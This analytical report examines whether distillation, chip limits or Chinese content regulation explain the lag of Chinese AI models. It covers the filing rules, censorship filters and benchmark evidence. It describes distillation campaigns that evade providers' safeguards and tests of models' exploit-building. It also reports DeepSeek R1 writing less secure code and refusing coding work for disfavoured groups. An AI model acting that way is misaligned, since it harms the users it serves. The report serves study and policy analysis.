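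None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, and Alibaba did not immediately respond in June. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the allegations "groundless" and credited scientific self-reliance. The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

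Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and supports export controls, but its evidence is fairly specific. It traced accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) adds evidence from outside the American companies. It draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output.

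Distillation is not illegal in itself, although Anthropic's terms of service forbid these uses. American developers routinely distil their own models, and some also train on the output of Chinese ones. Gordon (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model.

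Some analysts give more credit to efficiency. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had cut the complexity of attention calculations "by an order of magnitude" because they had less computing power. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, has said that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. Burke's figure fits DeepSeek's results for very long texts, but it doesn't apply to the whole cost of training. Chinese developers also publish many of their methods, and a published method can narrow the gap only until American companies adopt it.

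Low prices are weak evidence for either explanation. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 costs $50, but the difference reflects profit margins as well as computing costs.

Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their models' capability comes from distillation. Anthropic believes that the companies' progress depends on it "in significant part", but counting exchanges shows how much data a company collected, not how much its model improved. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, and none of the accused companies has published such a comparison.

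### Why following is cheaper than leading

A developer at the frontier has to use computing power on experiments that fail. Suppose ten ideas look promising, each takes the same computing power to test, and only one works. The leader may test all ten, while a follower that learns which idea worked tests only that one. The follower could then keep up in research with a tenth of the chips, though it would still struggle to match the leader's largest training runs.

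Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem to fit this pattern. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 and published little about how it worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach worked, so it knew where to use its chips. However, distillation may also have helped, because the US agencies date DeepSeek's distillation campaigns to late 2024.

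Published research helps followers too. According to arxiviq, K3's attention design builds on two published designs, Mamba-2 and Gated Delta Networks, and on a compression method that DeepSeek introduced in V2. DeepSeek and Moonshot both train with Muon, a published method for adjusting a model's parameters. Chinese developers publish so much that they partly pool their experiments, so comparing one Chinese company's chips with one American company's understates what each Chinese company can learn.

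This advantage shrinks as a follower gets closer to the frontier, since there is less left to copy. It can explain a short lag better than a Chinese lead. American developers can also reduce it by publishing less or keeping their best models private. In late 2025, DeepSeek thought the gap between closed and open models was widening, even though open developers had plenty of published work to draw on.

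### The restrictions of autumn 2026

Osmonbekov (2026) reported that American export controls did not cover large-scale distillation in June. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the government had neither put the accused companies on the Entity List over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy against it. The September advisory recommended better detection and more information sharing between companies. It also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them, which could give worse answers to ordinary customers suspected by mistake.

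Most of the practical restrictions therefore came from the developers. In October, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. It also strengthened the separation between its older and newer models.

These defences seem to be having some effect. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). The new limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. These accounts come from anonymous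 sources, and a company that is late for other reasons might blame the restrictions.

If the lag widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the limits on distillation or on chips caused it, because both arrived within weeks of each other. The skills affected may help separate the two, since losing distilled data should first affect programming, tool use and other skills that developers teach in post-training, while losing chips should also delay new base models. Comparing companies may also help. ByteDance is not among the six that the agencies named, so if it kept pace while the others fell behind, distillation would look more important. The comparison would be imperfect, because ByteDance has more money than most of its rivals and may have distilled American models without being named. Content rules could not explain a sudden widening unless Beijing tightened them at the same time.

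A steady lag would be harder to interpret. Distillation might have contributed little, or Chinese developers might have replaced it with better methods of their own. The defences might also be failing to stop it, since the resellers' networks automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one. Even effective defences may take several releases to show their full effect, because data that companies have already collected will remain useful for some time and Chinese developers can distil one another's open-weight models.

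## What Chinese rules require of a language model

The Interim Measures, China's main regulation of generative AI, apply to services that a company offers to the public. They do not require a company to get permission to train a model, however capable, or to use it internally. If the Measures weaken Chinese models, they must do so through the changes developers make to offer a model in China.

### What the Interim Measures cover and forbid

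Seven government bodies, including the CAC, issued the Measures in July 2023. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other organisations that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. According to the English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 22 extends the rules to services offered through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

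The exemption is wide enough that a developer can train a model, test it and give it to its own staff without filing anything. The Measures also don't apply to services offered only abroad. They don't mention open-weight models. They clearly cover a company that uses such a model to run a public chatbot in China, but putting the weights online is not obviously a service to the public.

Article 4 contains the political requirements. Anyone who provides or uses these services must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that the law prohibits. The article lists incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harm to national security or the country's image, separatism, terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information. The English translation leaves out the verb of this ban, but the Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*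 (2024), has 不得生成, "must not generate". On discrimination and accuracy, the article requires only "effective measures".

The Measures set out what a provider must do after its model gives a forbidden answer, although even one such answer breaks the ban on paper. That strictness seems to support the LessWrong writer's view that a company can guarantee compliance only with a weak model, but the Measures allow for correction. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. Unless another law sets the penalty, officials start with a warning, public criticism or an order to fix the problem, and suspend the service only if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

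Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal information. Inspectors can ask them to explain where the data came from.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an official filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, these services include all typical chatbots and image generators, as the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise explains in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers.

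### The thresholds in the technical standard

The Measures contain no numbers. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied them in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China built on that document in a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped to draft the standard. Its designation, GB/T 45654, marks it as voluntary, but it supports the filing process, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it.

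Both documents list 31 risks. Eight concern socialist core values and nine concern discrimination. The others are commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The table gives the main thresholds, which are the same in both documents.

| What the developer measures | Threshold | Place in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or unhealthy content in a single data source | At most 5% | Main text |
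| Model's answers free of all 31 risks, before any filtering | At least 90% | Main text |
| Sampled training data free of the listed risks | At least 96% in manual checks, 98% in software checks | Reference appendix |
| Size of the keyword library | At least 10,000 | Reference appendix |
| Size of the main bank of test questions | At least 2,000 | Reference appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 in the bank, at least 95% refused | Reference appendix |
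| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 in the bank, at most 5% refused | Reference appendix |

The refusal rates were firm requirements in 2024, but the 2025 standard includes them in a suggested test method. Its main text requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or clearly meant to elicit illegal content, and answer all others.

None of these thresholds requires perfection. A tester draws at least 1,000 questions from the main bank, and a model tested on 1,000 can give 100 bad answers and still pass. The tester also draws at least 300 questions from each refusal bank. If the tester draws 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The LessWrong writer assumed a guarantee that the approval test does not require.

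The cap on refusals also makes the test harder, because a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse everything to do with Chinese politics. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model has to discuss these acceptably, which takes more careful training than refusing does.

The 5% limit on data sources could force a developer to discard useful text. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If a sample suggests that 6% of a large forum's posts are illegal or unhealthy, the developer must drop the whole forum. Developers could lose even more text if officials strictly enforced the rules on personal information, because web text is full of names. The suggested test is to sample at least 4,000 items of training data and check that the developer has consent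 or another legal basis for every item that contains personal information. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given the "cutthroat competition" in Chinese AI.

The 2025 standard also dropped two requirements of the earlier standard, TC260-003, and loosened a third. TC260-003 banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, which probably included Wikipedia, a common source of training text. It also required providers to build only on models that had completed the filing. Finally, it required companies to act against users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, but companies can now set their own limit.

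### Rules added in 2025 and 2026

The newer rules mostly cover labels and particular kinds of product. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, describes three sets of rules that took effect after the summer of 2025 and a draft from April 2026.

- Since September 2025, providers have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and hidden identifying data in the file. Platforms have to check for both.
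- Since March 2026, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies have had to follow rules on ethics review. Outside experts must examine three kinds of high-risk work, including models that can guide public thinking.
- Since July 2026, providers of AI companions have had to assess their safety, for example when they launch or reach a million registered users. They may not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors. Ordinary assistants and question-answering services are exempt.
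- The draft would require a constant on-screen label for "digital humans" such as virtual presenters.

Only the ethics rules apply to research that never becomes a public service, so they reduce the freedom that the Interim Measures leave to laboratories. But a service does not need a second expert review if its filing already included an ethics review. The other rules may inconvenience product teams, but there is no obvious reason they would make a model worse at programming.

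Enforcement has also become more active. In July 2026 the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 14,000 products in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). China's planning agency also said it was speeding up work on a general AI law.

### From application to release

Suppose a company in Guangzhou wants to launch a chatbot on a new model. It has to make two filings, a "dual filing" requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe. The algorithm filing dates from 2022, when the CAC introduced it for recommendation systems. Bit Wise's interviewees considered it largely a formality. The generative AI filing is much harder, because officials test the model itself. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* sets out the steps:

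1. The company reports to the provincial office of the CAC and gets a filing form.
2. It tests its own model and writes a safety assessment.
3. It submits the assessment with its rules for labelling data, its blocked keywords, its test questions and some test accounts.
4. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
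5. The national CAC reviews the documents and the technology once more. If the model passes, the company receives a filing number. If it fails, the company has to apply again.

The company must supply test accounts both with and without its moderation layer, the filters it puts around the model, so that officials can see the model's unfiltered answers. The standard's 90% threshold also applies to unfiltered answers.

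A company that builds its product on someone else's filed model, through an API, only has to register with the provincial office and does not submit a safety assessment. By the end of February 2026, 481 applications had registered this way, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

Scholars disagree about whether the main filing amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies only have to register their assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. The evidence favours Sheehan for public chatbots. The lawyers described repeated rounds of fine-tuning and testing before launch. One said that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but some companies may repeat this process for a long time.

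After launch, the company must display the model's name and filing number. It also needs staff to monitor the service and a channel for complaints. The standard suggests updating the keywords at least weekly and the test questions at least monthly. After an important update to the model, the company must organise its own safety assessment again. Bit Wise also found signs that the CAC stays in contact with providers, much as it does when supervising other online platforms.

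### How long approval takes

Neither the Interim Measures nor the Guangzhou guide sets a time limit for the generative AI filing. The best account of an actual case is in a Financial Times article of July 2024. Officials had made ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI take part in reviews, according to the extract in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons. The model passed the second after months of "guessing and adjusting", NBC Chicago reported.

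This comes from one anonymous source in the early days of the system. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* gives a maximum of 40 working days, but that is for the lighter algorithm filing. A first-time applicant in 2024 should probably have expected to wait several months. That August, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the process and reduce companies' costs.

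The number of approvals has since grown quickly. Bit Wise cites a CAC count of 190 models that had completed the filing by August 2024. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and 748 by the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC approved more than eight a week during 2025. It publishes only successful filings, so the totals don't show how many companies were waiting or for how long.

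For the developers that matter most to the gap, the release record is probably better evidence. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, an updated version in August and V4.1-Flash in October. It would have struggled to keep this pace if each release had spent many months in review, so updates probably either pass review faster or need only the company's own assessment. Long delays are more likely to affect a new company's first product.

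### How developers build compliance into a service

Developers can filter a model's training data and adjust its behaviour in post-training. They can also add separate programs that check the user's question, web search results and the model's answer.

The standard first requires developers to filter all training data, using methods such as keywords, automatic classifiers and manual checks. Filtering cannot fully prevent a model from producing objectionable statements, because there is too much text to filter perfectly and a model can generate ones that were not in its training data.

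In post-training, the developer collects questions that prompt risky answers from the model, trains it on better answers and tests it again. At least one reviewer must approve each example written for this purpose. The standard also requires developers to treat safety as one of the main measures of a model's quality during training, so they cannot rely entirely on a filter added at the end.

The outer layers are easier for outsiders to study. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five Chinese chatbots in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They chose 80 sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese information controls and wrote each one in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025, a script typed all 240 versions into every chatbot five times, with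 web search available. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and each service so they could compare what the service sent with what appeared on the screen.

| Service | Versions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Where most blocks occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output (79%) |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 117 | Output (53%), after web search (32%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
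| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 | Input (89%) |

An input filter rejects a question before it reaches the model. Each service's filter, except Baidu-Chat's, blocked the same questions in every run. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao rejected a question in Chinese about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

Web search creates a different risk because it can bring in foreign pages that never passed through the developer's data filters. Kimi, DeepSeek and Baidu-Chat sometimes retrieved search results and then stopped before writing anything. Baidu-Chat also cut off some searches before the results arrived. Among questions that passed the input filter, DeepSeek answered 88% when it did not search and 22% when it did. The search results may have triggered a filter, or DeepSeek may have searched mainly for more sensitive questions.

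An output filter checks the answer while the model is writing it and withdraws it if something forbidden appears. When the researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China was, the model correctly answered Xi Jinping, and the service then replaced the answer with a content warning. DeepSeek and Qwen typically sent almost the whole answer before blocking it. Output filters were much less consistent than input filters because a model words its answer differently each time. Of 349 cases in which a service withdrew an answer to a question, only 29 recurred in all five runs.

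Training models to comply was even less reliable. Among about 6,000 responses, Ablove and colleagues found only 57 fixed refusals that came from the models themselves. When asked why the foreign minister Qin Gang had lost his post, Qwen described it as a normal rotation of officials in one of five runs, and cited the official account and reports of an affair in the other four. Because this training is unreliable, companies also need outer filters.

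The study measured open blocking, so it usually counted an evasive or one-sided response as an answer. Doubao's low figure may therefore mean that ByteDance had trained more of its compliance into the model. A Fudan University laboratory had earlier given ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4%, compared with 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. The study's results describe early 2025, before the national standard took effect. The researchers tested from their university and from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, not from mainland China.

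The effect of censorship on a model's capability depends heavily on which layer of the system censors its answers. An input or output filter doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model's abilities stay the same. When DeepSeek's service deleted an answer, the model had usually written most of it already, and someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filter.

Changes to the training data and post-training do alter the parameters, so any side effects stay with the model wherever it runs and whatever the task. A developer that wants approval cannot avoid such changes altogether, because of the 90% threshold and the unfiltered test accounts. It could limit the harm from post-training by adding the political training last and only to a Chinese version, which would take few extra chips. Limiting the changes in training data to a Chinese version would take far more chips,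 because the developer would have to pre-train a second model.

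## Whether compliance makes models less capable

Compliance with Chinese content rules may cause wrong or missing answers on political subjects, worse performance on unrelated tasks such as programming, or later releases. Bad political answers alone cannot explain the estimated lag of four to six months, because the tests used for that estimate contain hardly any political questions. Worse performance on unrelated tasks or later releases could explain part of it.

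### Wrong and missing answers on political subjects

For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu collected 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew on events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They asked four Chinese and five American models all the questions, usually in 100 separate conversations each. They tested DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 and the other seven models in 2023. The table shows the results for questions in Chinese.

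| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no less accurate than the GPT models by this measure, so BaiChuan's main fault was not answering. Some of the wrong answers disputed the question or left out the main point, and others were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

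Weak technology or one-sided training text could also produce bad answers, so Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. Models refused more often in Chinese, but the language mattered much less than the developer's country. The Chinese models also refused 30 milder questions far less often, which a generally poor model would not do. Both results suggest deliberate restriction, though Pan and Xu caution that an observational study cannot prove that regulation caused it.

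Later models show the same pattern. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading official narratives as American models did. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Using a larger set of questions, CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of official talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The same weights produce the answers in both languages, so they probably contain many of the facts missing from the Chinese answers.

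For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored but that three other models did not classify as harmful. R1 answered 97% of them with a stock statement favourable to China and refused the other 3%. In both cases it skipped the reasoning it normally writes before answering. This looks like a narrow, automatic response that R1 has learned, which could leave its reasoning on other subjects intact.

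Counting refusals can mislead if the prompts are badly chosen. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an earlier set of prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, because many of them asked for something harmful.

In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) asked language models 300 questions from a mock approval test published by Fudan University and a Chinese standards institute. Seventeen Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7% of them, compared with 5.8% for four Western models. Four models that Japanese companies had built on Alibaba's Qwen refused or hedged on 11.7%, so further training abroad seems to remove much, but not all, of the restriction. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* likewise reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official framing.

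### Spillover into other countries' politics

Political training can also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asian affairs, reports an experiment in which four Chinese models answered 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan in April 2026. The questions ranged from national cuisine to the treatment of political opposition. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3. A 2 meant that material about China had displaced much of the answer, and a 3 meant that it had displaced nearly all of it.

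Excluding Taiwan, just under 10% of the English answers (551 of 5,760) scored 2 or 3. In one of these, Kimi was asked how Australia viewed the international order, and its answer soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The table covers the ten topics with the most answers scoring 2 or 3.

| Model | Answers displaced by Chinese messaging, in English | In Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
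| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

The effect depended on the topic and not on a country's relations with Beijing. Questions about cuisine, geography, education and most economic subjects got normal answers unless they concerned Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first said that the island belongs to China. Qwen's low figures on the other countries suggest that a developer can comply with the rules and still avoid most of this spillover.

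CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and had no human panel to check the scores. It reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts. Some hosts may add their own instructions, so the failures may not all come from the models' weights. According to an Estonian report described by StopFake, DeepSeek also inserted Chinese positions into answers about the war in Ukraine. When asked about atrocities in Bucha, it added that China had always supported peace and dialogue.

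### Spillover into programming

The best evidence of harm to an unrelated skill is in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The American security company gave R1 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, such as who the customer was or where it was based. It ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of this detail, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another model judged whether the code was secure. It was right about vulnerable code 91% of the time in a sample of 85 answers that a person also graded.

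R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added detail, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Its code for Uyghurs or for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, was also significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full solution in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%, but a rise from 19% to 27.2% is an increase of 43%. If both figures use all 250 answers, the number of flawed programs rose from about 48 to 68. The largest of 121 noisy results usually overstates the true effect. Still, several of the significant effects involved subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

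CrowdStrike does not know the cause. It suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association affected the code it writes. DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train the model to write insecure programs.

This effect can explain very little of the general gap, because programming tests do not normally mention Tibet or Falun Gong. According to Lawfare, R1's rate without such words was 19%, close to the 16% of a Western open-source model. A company that builds software for a Uyghur organisation has good reason to worry about the result, but forecasters can learn little from it about how well Chinese models will program in general.

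### Scores before and after political retraining

If political training had reduced R1's general ability, removing its political refusals might restore some of that ability. Two American companies retrained R1 to answer sensitive questions and compared it with the original. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that its retrained version performed on par with the original in mathematics and reasoning. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports the same for general knowledge and reasoning, with a version that answered 99.3% of the test questions on subjects R1 had blocked.

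Neither company reported a general gain in capability. Both would have had reason to advertise one, since a more candid and more capable model would have been easier to promote. Microsoft found that Perplexity's version had become significantly worse at a set of Chinese mathematics problems. Retraining can therefore itself do damage, which might hide a small gain.

The comparison could also miss some losses in capability. Retraining a finished model does not replace all the text that its developer left out of pre-training, and R1 is nearly two years old. Neither company's account covers the long agentic tasks on which the newest models compete. But if the political training in R1's weights had seriously weakened its reasoning, at least one of the two retrained versions should probably have reasoned better than the original.

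DeepSeek's updates provide a rougher test. China Media Project's *China’s Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that the share of complete answers to sensitive questions in Chinese fell from 52% with V3 to 30% with the first R1. The next version, R1-0528, gave even more stock replies, and CAISI later called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Yet R1-0528 was much more capable than the first R1, scoring 45% rather than 25% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and 88% rather than 75% on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament. DeepSeek changed other things at the same time, so these figures do not isolate the effect of compliance, but within a few months other improvements had outweighed any capability lost to it.

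### Where the gap is widest

If content rules caused the gap directly, it should be widest on political and social subjects and absent in mathematics and code. The table shows CAISI's results by subject from July 2026, except for the ARC-AGI-2 scores, which come from its May evaluation. That evaluation did not include GLM-5.2.

| Subject | Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
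| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 46% | Not tested |
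| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 39% |
| Hacking | ExploitBench | 41% | Not tested | 21% |

The three models perform almost equally well in competition mathematics. The large deficits are in rewriting software tools, abstract puzzles and hacking, which have no political content. CAISI's estimates of a six-to-eight-month lag come from subjects like these, so the lag would remain even if Chinese models answered every political question candidly.

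The table has no social subjects, but an earlier evaluation does. In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that includes law, history, philosophy and economics as well as science. Kimi scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On MMMLU, which covers a similar range in many languages, Kimi was four and a half points behind. On Cybench, a hacking test, it scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The gap was narrow on exams that include social subjects and wide in a technical field. If censorship directly made models less capable, we would expect the opposite. However, few exam questions touch on topics forbidden in China, and the studies of political refusal show that Chinese models do fall behind on such questions.

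The hacking results can also be used to check whether refusals lower the scores. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tasks that CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gave Kimi K3 in July 2026. In ExploitBench, a model has to build the most powerful attack it can from a known flaw in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 never achieved it in 41 attempts, while the most capable American models managed it in 20 on average.

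The second task simulates an attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best of them completed it in six or seven of ten.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying either task. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks. Refusals therefore do not explain why the Chinese models did less well on these tasks.

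These results are strong evidence against censorship as a direct cause of the gap. They do not rule out that political training reduces ability in general, in programming as easily as in history. But to explain the gap, that loss would have to lower scores sharply on private software tests while barely changing them on contest mathematics and public software tests, and there is no obvious reason why political training would do that.

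### Other explanations for the pattern

These tests may make Chinese models look closer to parity in mathematics than they are, because every model scores above 95%. The Stanford set has only 58 problems and the Princeton set, PUMaC, has 55, so a difference of two points is about one problem. Kimi K3's lag on the much harder FrontierMath problems suggests that Chinese models may be behind in mathematics too. That would make the gap more even across subjects and weaken the best evidence against a general loss of ability. It would not connect the gap to politics, because a shortage of chips could also weaken a model in every subject.

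Training aimed at public tests probably explains some of the difference between GPT-5.5's leads over GLM-5.2 on two programming tests. GPT-5.5's odds of success were only 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but about five times as high on the private PortBench. Content rules should affect both tests equally. The tasks also differ, since PortBench involves porting a whole tool to another programming language, while SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing a reported fault.

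The Decoder attributes K3's weakness in hacking to distillation from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the tests, which revealed skills that an outside customer could hardly have copied. But the Chinese models also did badly at porting a harmless software tool and solving abstract puzzles, and these filters would not block such requests.

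A model can also trail by many percentage points while being only a few months behind. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older, while its overall ability matched that of a model about six months older. American models had improved so quickly at hacking that a few months made a large difference. This can explain GLM-5.2's poor hacking scores without a special cause such as filtered distillation, though such a cause may still apply to K3.

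A shortage of computing power fits the pattern fairly well, because models need extensive reinforcement learning to do well on long software and hacking tasks, and Chinese developers have had to ration it. The scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the deficit comes from that shortage and how much from weaker methods or less useful data.

### The case for a hidden cost

A real compliance cost could exist in places that these tests do not reach. The best argument concerns open-ended agents. A chatbot that answers one question has one chance to produce something forbidden, but an agent that browses the web and writes reports has a chance at every step. If the probability of a forbidden output is p at each step, the probability of at least one in n steps is

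1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.1%, an agent has a 2% chance of a violation in 20 steps and a 63% chance in 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, but because the risk grows with the number of steps, a developer might accept it for a chatbot and still limit what an agent can read or do. If developers then gave agents less practice on the open web, their models would become less capable at the kind of work that is growing most in importance.

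So far there is little sign that compliance makes models less capable. DeepSeek trained V3.2 to search the web, and Moonshot improved K3.1 Pro mainly in long programming tasks. GLM-5.2 kept working without refusing in CAISI's ExploitBench runs, which allowed up to 300 turns. Most work for programming agents also doesn't involve politics, so p may be far below 0.1%. The argument is stronger for agents that research current affairs, where the CEIAS results suggest that failures would be frequent.

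Compliance might also weaken models by limiting the text they are trained on. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) reports on an East Asia Forum article that called restricted information a serious limitation of models such as DeepSeek. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have removed subjects such as protests from much of the Chinese text available for training. Ito and Takaguchi note that the 2024 technical standard's ban on blocked sources also covered Wikipedia. A model trained without frank argument about politics might be worse at judging evidence or understanding people, and a mathematics test would not detect this.

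But Chinese developers can train on other foreign text, and the 2025 standard dropped that ban. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released days after the standard took effect, came within half a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek's V4-Pro later answered more short factual questions correctly than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. If filtering leaves gaps in these models' knowledge, the gaps are probably mostly in political subjects.

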